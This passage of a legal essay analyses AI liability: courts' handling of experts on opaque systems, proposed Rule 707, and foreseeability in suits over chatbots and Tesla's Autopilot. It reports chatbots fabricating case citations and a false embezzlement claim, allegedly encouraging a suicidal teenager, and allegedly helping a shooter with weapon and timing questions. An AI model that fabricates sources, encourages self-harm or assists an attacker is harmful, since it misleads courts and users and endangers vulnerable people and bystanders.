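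The Directive will provide some evidence, because similar products will fall under different rules depending on whether they reached the European market before or after December 9. Researchers could compare how often injured people recover compensation, how much the disputes cost, and how well manufacturers keep logs. They would have to account for changes in the products and for unreported settlements.

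## Who may testify about what the system does

A court that has obtained a system's code or logs still needs someone to explain them. The people who know the system best usually work for the company that built it, which gives them a reason to defend it. Outside experts are more independent but often have to work from descriptions, samples and outputs. Judges disagree about whether an outsider can reliably describe how a system behaves, and about how much to trust the developer's account.

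Some experts explain how a system works. Others measure its effects on people, which they can often do without knowing how it works. Others use AI tools to form opinions on a different subject, such as what an investment would have earned.

An outside expert's knowledge of a system can weaken the case for inspecting it. Cen and colleagues point out that in *Chubbs*, the judges thought the defense's evident understanding of TrueAllele's published method undercut its request for the code. But many programs could implement the same method while processing data differently or using different thresholds, and an expert who knows only the method can't tell which program produced the result.

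### Michigan's fraud software

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims. Five people the agency had accused of fraud sued its officials, the company that coded MiDAS (FAST Enterprises), and a company that helped manage the project (CSG Government Solutions). They argued that software, not an official, had found them guilty, without proper notice or a fair hearing.

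The defendants replied that human examiners had decided each case. They planned to support this with testimony from agency employees who had read the plaintiffs' files. CSG also tried to put the responsibility on the state. Its hired expert, Todd Trivett, wrote that the company had only recorded the rules and decision trees that state officials dictated.

In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2021), Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan let employees of the agency and the companies explain MiDAS from their experience of it. He noted that the *Daubert* factors fit such testimony poorly, so these witnesses did not have to give an error rate. He relied on an earlier appeals court decision about a tax agent who had interpreted the output of forensic software. That court compared the agent to a police officer who explains drug dealers' slang.

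This comparison works for explaining what the system's terms mean. One agency employee, Kristina Kratz, explained that "batch" in a claim file means that MiDAS changed the status of a fraud case automatically. But someone can run a program for years without learning how often it is wrong, because the agency doesn't learn of mistakes that nobody appeals.

Lawson did exclude some testimony. He barred an examiner from testifying that MiDAS was not a form of artificial intelligence, because nothing showed the basis for that opinion. He barred Trivett from saying that CSG could not have committed the alleged "wrongful practices", because that was a legal conclusion. But he allowed Clayton Tierney, who had managed the project for the state, to testify about a damaging statistic. After an earlier settlement, the agency had reviewed its fraud findings, and some people concluded that it had reversed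 more than 90% of them. Tierney would say this figure was misleading because the reviewers had applied different rules. He may have been right, and an independent expert could have checked by applying the original rules to a sample of the same cases.

The plaintiffs ended up with no expert to do this. They had chosen Christian Sandvig, a University of Michigan professor who studies algorithms and bias. In March 2020 they disclosed his name without a full report, saying that the defendants had not provided "critical information" their experts needed. Lawson gave them four more weeks. After that deadline passed, the plaintiffs' lawyers told FAST that the experts would advise but not testify. FAST and CSG said this was why they had not hired their own experts on how MiDAS worked. In June the plaintiffs named Sandvig again, this time as a rebuttal witness who would say, among other things, that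 MiDAS was biased and could not weigh evidence.

Lawson excluded Sandvig because the plaintiffs had still not supplied a proper report and most of his planned testimony supported their own case instead of answering a defense expert. The exclusion was fair to the defendants, given what the lawyers had told FAST. Lawson did not decide whether an outsider could explain MiDAS. But deadlines are harder on an outside expert, who has to wait for records, than on employees who already know the system.

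The plaintiffs could still use the claim files. An entry marked "batch" would contradict the claim that a person had decided. An examiner's name would support that claim, but more weakly, because the examiner might have just accepted the software's suggestion.

### What Trivago's ranking favored

The judge in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) had much better evidence about an algorithm. Trivago compares hotel prices from different booking sites, and it displayed one offer for each hotel in large green type. The consumer regulator said this led people to think the offer was the cheapest or otherwise the best, when Trivago had chosen it mainly for the fee the booking site would pay for each click. Trivago said price mattered more than the fee.

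The algorithm gave each offer a score based on its price, the fee and several other factors, and the offer with the highest score won. The regulator called Victor Bajanov, a data analyst, and Trivago called David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard. Both studied Trivago's data for four cities on three dates.

Bajanov did not at first have the weights that the algorithm gave to each factor, so he estimated them from the data. He concluded that price had the most influence on an offer's score, followed by the fee. Parkes had the real weights. The experts agreed that price had the largest effect on the score on two of the three dates, whichever set of weights they used, so Bajanov's estimates had led him to the right conclusion about price on those dates.

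Bajanov and Parkes disagreed about what made an offer win. Bajanov trained a model to predict the winning offer, using gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. He then measured how much each factor contributed to the model's predictions. The fee accounted for 53% to 59% and price for about 1%. Parkes instead changed the prices and fees, ran the actual algorithm again and recorded how the winners changed. By his measure, price accounted for 46% to 60% and the fee for 34% to 45%.

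Both results can be true of the same algorithm. Suppose that the formula is:

score = (5 × fee) − price

Three sites offer a room for $200, $201 and $202, and would pay Trivago fees of $1, $3 and $2. Their scores are −195, −186 and −192, and the $201 offer wins because of its fee. In many results like this one, the fee would predict the winner and price would seem irrelevant, because the prices hardly differ. But if the winning site raised its price by $10, its score would fall to −196 and it would come last.

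Justice Mark Moshinsky saw no need to choose between the two methods, because they answered different questions and the fee was very significant even by Parkes's measure. He could rely on facts both experts accepted. In 66.8% of listings, the algorithm had picked a more expensive offer over a cheaper one. When it did, the fee explained the choice more often than any other factor, and in 95.9% of those listings the chosen offer had a higher fee than the cheapest one. The chosen offer was within 1% of the lowest price in 63.1% of listings, and more than 10% above it in about 11%.

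Parkes also suggested that a high fee might be a sign of a better offer, since a booking site would pay more for clicks likely to become bookings. He compared 85 pairs of offers and found that the winning offers tended to have more extras, such as free cancellation. Moshinsky did not accept the inference, because neither expert knew how booking sites set their fees, and Parkes had not estimated what the extras were worth to a customer.

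The algorithm adjusted each fee using a "landing page score", which Trivago had described in writing as a measure of the quality of the booking site's page. Moshinsky refused to assume that the score worked as described, because no Trivago employee had testified and neither expert could examine how the company calculated it. Trivago lost the case and its appeal, and the penalties came to A$44.7 million, according to the regulator's statement *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*.

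Much of this clarity came from the procedure. The experts had the same data, met before the trial, wrote a joint report on nine questions and testified side by side. The courtroom was closed during their testimony to protect Trivago's secrets. The judge could see that they agreed about nearly everything the algorithm had done and disagreed mainly about what "important" meant. If they had testified separately, he might have heard only two conflicting figures for the fee's importance, 59% and 34%.

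### Measuring the harm from social media

An expert on the effects of a system usually has to show that it can cause a certain kind of harm, which lawyers call general causation. Whether it harmed the plaintiff is a separate question, called specific causation. In September 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled on 11 general causation experts in the California cases against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. She let ten of them testify, as Bronstad (2025), in *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*, reports, but she limited what some of them could say. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) explains her decisions, including these four:

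| Expert | Basis for the opinion | What the expert could say | What Kuhl excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Goldfield, research scientist | A review of meta-analyses from the past five years | Social media platforms can harm young people's mental health | That the companies knew or should have known of the risk |
| Kara Bagot, psychiatrist | A review of studies and company documents | Overuse can cause or worsen depression, anxiety and eating disorders | What the companies knew or intended |
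| Arturo Bejar, former Meta engineering director | His work at Meta and his later tests of Instagram | Certain features encourage excessive use, and safety features did not work | That social media use causes mental illness |
| Lotte Rubaek, psychologist | Her treatment of young people who harm themselves | Nothing on general causation | Her opinion that platform design can lead to self-harm |

California has its own test for expert evidence, from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A judge asks whether the expert's material can reasonably support the opinion, but does not settle scientific disputes. Kuhl relied on a 2024 appeals court ruling that let experts testify that diesel exhaust had caused a railway worker's lymphoma, even though no study had specifically linked the exhaust to his cancer. The court reasoned that the first victims of a new danger should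 not lose because researchers haven't finished studying it. Kuhl contrasted this with a case about a diabetes drug, in which an expert had relied on a single trial whose researchers warned that the result might be a false positive.

Goldfield had a broader basis because he combined his review with a Bradford Hill analysis, which uses nine criteria to judge whether a correlation reflects cause and effect. The criteria include how strong the correlation is, whether different studies find it, whether the exposure came first and whether more exposure leads to more harm. The companies objected that he had grouped different platforms and different mental health problems together. Kuhl answered that they had given her no evidence of which features each platform had at different times, and that they could challenge his assumptions at trial.

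The companies mainly objected that none of the experts had separated the effects of the platforms' design from the effects of what people posted. Kuhl gave the good legal answer that an expert who says autoplay can cause harm does not have to show that posts are harmless, and that jurors often have to separate one cause of distress from another.

Her scientific answer was less convincing. Many of the studies had measured social media use without looking at what the teenagers saw, and she thought this suggested that the harm did not depend on content. But if one post in ten caused all the harm, teenagers who spent more time on the app would see more of those posts, and a study that counted only hours would still find that heavier users were worse off. When the companies' lawyers asked Bagot whether any study had shown people the same posts with different features, she couldn't name one. That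 was a reason to cross-examine her, though perhaps not to exclude her testimony.

Kuhl excluded Rubaek because Rubaek had not reviewed the research systematically and could not show how her patients' experiences supported a conclusion about the platforms' features. Meta had once appointed Rubaek to a panel of experts on suicide and self-injury, but Kuhl did not think this made her an expert on the effects of Meta's software. A clinician can still be useful on specific causation. MLex's *Calif. judge draws evidentiary lines ahead of bellwether social-media trial* (2026) reports that Kuhl later allowed treating physicians to give opinions on causation that they had formed during treatment.

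Bejar's evidence shows how much an expert can learn about a system from outside it. After leaving Meta in 2021, he tested whether Instagram's safety features worked as advertised. The companies objected that he had followed no academic method. Kuhl accepted the tests because people who work on online safety routinely check products this way. She did not let him testify that the features caused depression, because he has no medical or statistical training.

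Kuhl found that Goldfield had no expertise that would help jurors decide what the companies knew, and she limited Bagot in the same way. Both could still discuss internal documents to explain their own opinions. Bejar could say more about what Meta knew, because he had worked there and would mostly testify about what he had seen.

The federal judge in charge of the parallel cases, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also admitted much of the plaintiffs' expert testimony on general causation. An article of advice for defense lawyers from the law firm Hollingsworth LLP argues that this was the kind of mistake the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was supposed to prevent, because the experts relied on general research about social media and did not reliably connect it to particular features. That objection has more force in federal court than it had in Kuhl's court, because Rule 702 requires whoever offers an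 expert to show that the method and its application are more likely than not reliable.

*Social Media Cos. Can't Nix Experts In Schools' Health Trial* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude six other experts, who addressed how social media had disrupted schools and what this had cost them. In March she excluded key opinions from the companies' own experts, according to the Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026).

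### Experts who rely on AI

An expert who uses AI to form an opinion may be relying on a system that even the expert cannot inspect. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust in New York, Charles Ranson testified about how much the trust had lost because the trustee had kept a property in the Bahamas. He had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his calculations, but he could not remember what he had asked it or say what sources it had used.

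Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular fund in 2004 would have been worth in 2021. He got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. These figures differ by about 0.3%, and many financial estimates are less precise. The bigger problem was that nobody could tell from Ranson's work whether Copilot was right, although anyone with the fund's past returns could have calculated the correct figure. Schopf ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing. He also found other faults in Ranson's figures, so the outcome did not depend on Copilot.

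In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Minnesota was defending a law against deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in elections. Its attorney general submitted an expert declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had produced the errors while he was drafting, and he stood by his opinions.

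Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the whole declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. She did not object to experts using AI for research, but Hancock had sworn that his statement was true without checking it. Excluding everything was harsh, since the rest of the declaration might have been sound. But a judge who finds invented sources can't easily know what else the expert failed to verify, and exclusion gives experts a strong reason to check.

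The error in *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025) was smaller. Music publishers had sued Anthropic over using song lyrics to train its model Claude, and the two sides disagreed about how large a sample of users' chats the company should hand over. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, supported its position with a declaration that cited a real article under the wrong title and authors. The company's lawyers said they had used Claude to format the citation and had missed the mistake. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck the paragraph that relied on the article and said the error weakened the credibility of the whole declaration.

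False citations are comparatively easy to catch because the other side can look them up, but the other side has nothing to check if an expert's conversation with a chatbot wasn't recorded. Experts could mostly fix this by saving the prompts and answers and recording which version of the model they used, though a saved answer can still be wrong.

### Proposed Rule 707

In these three cases a person signed the evidence and could answer for it. The federal committee that drafts rules of evidence has been more concerned about machine output presented without an expert. Law360 gives the example of a program that analyzes whether two works are similar enough to infringe copyright. If a musicologist gave an opinion on that question, a judge would have to examine her methods under Rule 702. If an office assistant presented the program's result, Rule 702 might not apply, because it is written for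 expert testimony.

Rule 901(b)(9) would still require evidence that the program produces an accurate result. But it is an authentication rule, used to decide whether evidence is what a party says it is, and judges generally require less proof for that than Rule 702 requires for expert opinions. A party could therefore face an easier test by leaving the expert out.

Proposed Rule 707 would remove that advantage. It would apply to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would have applied to the same evidence from a witness. The judge could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements for expert testimony. The proposal exempts "the output of basic scientific instruments".

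The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Williams (2026) reports in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* that the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposed rule addressed a speculative future problem. The American Bar Association called the proposed rule redundant. The American Association for Justice, a national bar association, thought it was too broad, according to Proskauer, Williams's law firm.

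Another objection was that the committee had borrowed the wrong test. One person who testified, quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), said judges should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" for machines and algorithms, and urged the committee to write standards for machines. The criticism is fair because Rule 702 requires "sufficient facts or data", which could mean a model's training data or what someone typed into it, and a model can have enough of one and too little of the other. But detailed standards could soon be out of date, and the general wording would let judges adapt.

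The proposal also has little to do with the disputes that courts have had. Experts vouched for the DNA results in *Wakefield* and *Gissantaner*, and Ranson vouched for his figures in *Weber*, so Rule 707 would not have applied in any of these cases even if the courts had used it. The committee's reporter, who drafts proposals for it, wanted to avoid a "confusing system" in which a judge has to assess the machine under Rule 707 and then the expert under Rule 702. But if the rule covers only machine output offered without an expert, a party can avoid it by hiring an expert who knows little about the machine. The judge would then have to use Rule 702 to find out what the expert understands.

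In June 2026 the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for revision and further study, along with a separate proposal on deepfakes. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for the fall. Until a rule takes effect, federal judges have to rely on Rules 702 and 901.

### Testing the experts

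Nobody has published an error rate for outside experts who examine opaque systems, or for developers who describe their own. Researchers could measure both. They would plant a known flaw in some copies of a program, such as a rule that discards evidence favorable to a suspect, and leave other copies unaltered. Outside experts would then try to identify the flawed copies. Some would have only sample outputs, some could run their own tests, and some could also read the code. The developer's staff would try to identify the flawed copies too.

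Suppose experts who could run their own tests found the flaw in 18 of 20 altered copies and wrongly reported one in only two of 20 unaltered copies. A judge would then have good reason to admit such an expert, even one who had never read the code. If they found the flaw in only five of the 20 altered copies, the judge should doubt such an expert's report that nothing is wrong and be more willing to order disclosure. The developer's results would show how far its staff can be trusted to find faults in their own product, at least when they know someone is checking.

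An experiment could also fill the gap in Bagot's evidence. Researchers could randomly split teenagers into two groups, show both the same posts in the same order, give only one group autoplay and endless scrolling, and compare how long each group stayed and how well they slept. A difference would be hard to attribute to the choice of posts, although a group that stayed longer might see more of them.

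Whether federal courts need Rule 707 depends on how often parties offer machine output without an expert, and how often that output is unreliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines federal opinions on authentication under that rule from January 2020 to April 2026. The committee could use such opinions to count the cases that Rule 707 would have covered. It would also need to check trial records, because a judge has no reason to write an opinion about a machine's output when nobody objects to it.

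## The defense that nobody could have foreseen it

Even if a plaintiff gets the records and the judge admits her experts, the company can still argue that nobody could have anticipated what its system did. This defense is readily available to developers of machine-learned systems, because no programmer wrote the harmful behavior and the engineers may have been as surprised as the victim. Judges disagree about how much a developer has to be able to predict. Few developers can claim surprise if it is enough to know that chatbots sometimes encourage disturbed users, but nearly all can if they had to anticipate a particular conversation.

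### Where foreseeability enters a case

Foreseeability matters at three points in a negligence suit. In many states it helps the judge decide whether the defendant owed a duty of care. It then helps the jury decide whether the defendant breached that duty, since a reasonable company takes more precautions against likely and serious dangers. It also limits liability, because a careless company does not have to pay for every remote consequence of its carelessness.

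The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of injury law, would leave foreseeability out of the decision about whether a duty exists. It presumes that anyone who creates a risk of physical harm owes reasonable care, and lets juries consider what was foreseeable when they decide whether a defendant breached that duty. This matters to AI companies because a judge who finds no duty can end a case before discovery, while a dispute about breach usually goes to a jury. Courts in Florida and California still consider foreseeability when they decide whether a duty exists.

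The Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the gun might go off, not because it was heavy, so he is not liable for the broken toe.

Courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, the paraffin vaporized and exploded, and he was badly burned. Nobody expected an explosion, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still held the workers' employer liable because anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

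A court can change the result by describing the kind of harm more narrowly. A year later, in *Doughty v. Turner*, English judges considered a factory accident in which a lid had slipped into a vat of molten chemicals. A splash was foreseeable, but the lid reacted with the chemicals and caused an eruption that burned a worker. The judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, so the worker lost the case.

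The same choice arises with chatbots. In April 2026 a federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a suit while similar state cases went ahead. The suit blames ChatGPT for a murder and suicide. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendants knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. He was deciding only whether to wait for the other cases. But if later judges treat suicide and violence as different kinds of harm, a company's knowledge of one will not prove it should have foreseen the other.

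### What the developer should have known

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

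Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers a million questions a year about medicines. Occasionally it gives a wrong dose and someone is seriously injured. The average loss per injury is $500,000. The company could prevent these injuries by adding a program that checks every dose, which would cost $1 million a year.

| Chance of injury per answer | Injuries a year | Expected loss | Is it careless to omit the checker? |
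|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | $500,000 | No |
| 1 in 500,000 | 2 | $1 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $5 million | Yes |

If a company honestly believes the chance of harm is one in a million when it is really one in 100,000, negligence law uses the estimate a reasonable developer would have reached. The jury therefore has to decide whether such a developer would have run the test that revealed the higher figure.

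The same arithmetic applies to that question. Suppose the company thought there was a 10% chance that the true risk was one in 100,000 and a 90% chance that it was one in a million. The expected loss is $950,000, slightly less than the checker costs, so without more information the company would reasonably do without it. But a test would have a 10% chance of revealing the higher risk, and the company would then spend $1 million to prevent $5 million in losses. The test is therefore worth 10% of $4 million, or $400,000. If it costs $100,000, a reasonable developer would run it, and a developer that failed to do so can't use its ignorance of the risk as a defense.

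Real juries rarely have such figures, and they already know that the accident happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Only 24% of those who judged in advance thought it should, compared with 57% of those who learned that a flood had followed. A developer therefore has good reason to fear that jurors will overestimate how predictable its system's failure was. The best protection is test results from before the release, provided the developer has kept them.

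### Garcia and the zone of risk

In April 2023, at age 14, Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbots that play characters. The app was rated suitable for children 12 and over. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to it and withdrew from his family and school. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google.

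In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims survive the companies' motions to dismiss.

The companies said they owed Sewell no duty. In Florida, a person is not normally liable for someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had physical control over her son, but argued that its control over the app was enough. Conway found no legal authority for that argument.

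She found a duty on other grounds, relying on *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), in which a man was hurt when his trenching machine hit an underground electric cable. Florida's Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever an activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", which it called a "zone of risk". The defendant must also be in a position to control the risk. Conway found Garcia's complaint "replete with allegations" that the companies knew of the dangers. It alleged that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same founders in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text. Conway concluded that the companies had created a foreseeable risk by releasing Character.AI to the public and could have controlled it.

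Her reasoning on this point is only a few sentences long and leaves the risk vague. A worry that people will read too much into a chatbot's words is different from a worry that a child will kill himself. Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, reads the ruling as requiring developers to anticipate the harms reasonably associated with giving minors a humanlike chatbot designed to hold their attention, but not the exact sequence of events. She also notes that Florida sets a low threshold for duty. Garcia would still have had to prove at trial that the companies took too little care and that this caused her son's death.

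Sayidali points out that a developer's internal tests and safety evaluations can become evidence that it foresaw the harm. This gives companies a reason not to look for dangers. In principle, the law removes that reason by judging a company on what a sensible test would have shown. But if the company never ran the test, the plaintiff has to prove what it would have shown, which is harder than producing an old email that shows the company knew of the danger.

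Conway also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product, since Garcia's strict liability claims required one. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, but a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as one after an allegedly distracted driver hit someone. Conway made the same distinction between an app and the ideas in it, so Garcia could sue over the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the chatbots' human mannerisms.

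This line is easier to draw for Lyft than for a chatbot. The alleged mannerisms, which included stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm", are part of the chatbot's text, and the same model produces the whole message. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. If that is enough, a plaintiff can describe almost any harmful message as a design defect, because some design choice always made it possible.

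Character Technologies also argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' output. Conway let the company assert its users' rights but still required it to show that the output was speech. The company compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, but she said it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" were like these in the ways that matter. She relied on Justice Barrett's question in *Moody* about whether a person has made an expressive choice when a language model determines the result. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

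*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output and that this protection would probably defeat most injury claims, including negligence. If so, the First Amendment question Conway postponed matters more than her ruling on duty.

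No higher court reviewed either ruling. Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, and on January 7, 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms, according to Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026). Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like these may give plaintiffs "false hope".

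### The driver who looked for his phone

A jury reached a verdict on foreseeability in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to pay attention. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

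Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and had therefore overridden Autopilot's control of the speed. McGee admitted that he was at fault but testified that he had trusted the car to brake if something was in front of it.

Manufacturers usually have to guard against misuse they can anticipate, and they can easily anticipate that people will stop watching the road in a car that steers itself. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash in Florida, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla's marketing also weakened its argument. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video where the person in the driver's seat was captioned as being "only there for legal reasons".

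In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. By dividing responsibility, the jurors could put most of the blame on McGee without treating his carelessness as an excuse for Tesla. *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by the defense law firm WSHB, calls this the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

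The jurors also saw data that had been missing for years. According to *The Washington Post*, the car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy, and Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the record. After the plaintiffs' expert recovered the data from the car's computer, Tesla found its copy and said it had made an honest mistake. The plaintiffs used the data to show that the car had detected the SUV before hitting it. This helped to show that an earlier warning or automatic braking was feasible, and so that a precaution was available at reasonable cost. The data did not prove that Tesla should have foreseen inattentive drivers, but there was other evidence of that.

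Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) that the verdict would create a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", and its page lists the appeal as pending. Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. The Chamber's argument is stronger when a safeguard is new and nobody yet knows whether it works.

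### Known errors and clear warnings

A developer can win a lawsuit over an error even if it foresaw the error. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. The summary falsely described the suit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. Riehl doubted this, soon confirmed that it was false, and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

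OpenAI first argued that Riehl knew the answer was false and that its terms of use warned that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable". Ballard Spahr (2024) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case in January 2024. OpenAI then won *Walters v. OpenAI* at summary judgment in May 2025, once there was evidence about what Riehl had seen and believed. Judge Tracie Cason gave several reasons, including that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact and that Walters had suffered no damage.

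Cason's reasoning on negligence bears most directly on foreseeability. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system it knew would sometimes invent things. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable no matter how much care it took. Walters had to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently, and he had no evidence of this. OpenAI had shown that it worked to reduce errors and repeatedly warned users. In Hand's terms, Walters had proved that P was above zero but had not identified a precaution whose cost he could compare with the loss.

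The warnings worked because Riehl was a skeptical journalist who could check the lawsuit himself. They would protect a company less if it told customers to rely on the chatbot, as Air Canada in effect did in *Moffatt*, or if the user was a distressed child. A warning also does not help someone like Benavides Leon, who never used the product.

Lawyers have tried a similar defense, saying they did not know chatbots invent cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a brief about a passenger's injury, and it supplied court decisions that did not exist. He told the judge he had not thought it could make up cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the decisions after the airline's lawyers and the court questioned whether they existed.

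ChatGPT had been public for only a few months when Schwartz used it, so his surprise was believable. Judges have since become less patient. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer said he had not known that AI tools fabricate quotations. The court fined him $10,000 and published its opinion as a warning to others.

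The lawyers' ignorance mattered little because their duty to check did not depend on knowing anything about chatbots. A lawyer who signs a brief certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law, and looking up a case takes a few minutes. Riehl made the equivalent check and nobody was harmed. Courts have so far consistently expected professionals to verify an answer when they can easily do so, whether that helps the developer or hurts the user.

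### When a user commits the crime

The defense is strongest when someone uses a chatbot and then decides to kill people. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, the widow of Tiru Chabba, who died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman. According to Rinkerman's summary, she says it encouraged his delusions, answered questions about weapons and about when the campus would be busiest, and had no adequate way to refer dangerous conversations to a person. No court has found that any of this is true.

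In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit over the FSU shooting. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow replied that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct.

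OpenAI's argument is a strong answer to the claim that it should have warned someone. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack, and a detector catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging only one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 1,000 of those flagged would be dangerous. The company can foresee that some user will attack someone, but it can't tell which user. If it reported everyone flagged to the police, thousands of people would come under suspicion for writing crime fiction or being angry. Human reviewers could narrow the list, but they would have to read many private conversations.

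American law also distinguishes between causing a risk and failing to stop one. Under the Restatement, people have no general duty to protect others from a danger they did not create, except in certain relationships. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. California's highest court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Unlike the therapist, a chatbot company has not examined its users and usually has no identified victim to protect.

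This distinction helps OpenAI less against the claim that ChatGPT's answers made the attack easier or more likely. On that theory OpenAI helped create the danger, and the widow can cite the same Florida "zone of risk" rule that Conway applied in *Garcia*, although Conway's ruling does not bind the judge in this case. OpenAI can reply that a deliberate murder by someone else breaks the chain of causation. New York's highest court gave that reason in November 2026, when it upheld the dismissal of the Buffalo claims against Meta, Google and Reddit. But an intervening crime does not always break the chain. A landlord who leaves a broken lock on an apartment building can't blame the burglar, because the lock was supposed to keep burglars out. The widow therefore has to show that reasonable care for a chatbot included safeguards against helping attackers, and that better safeguards would have made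 a difference.

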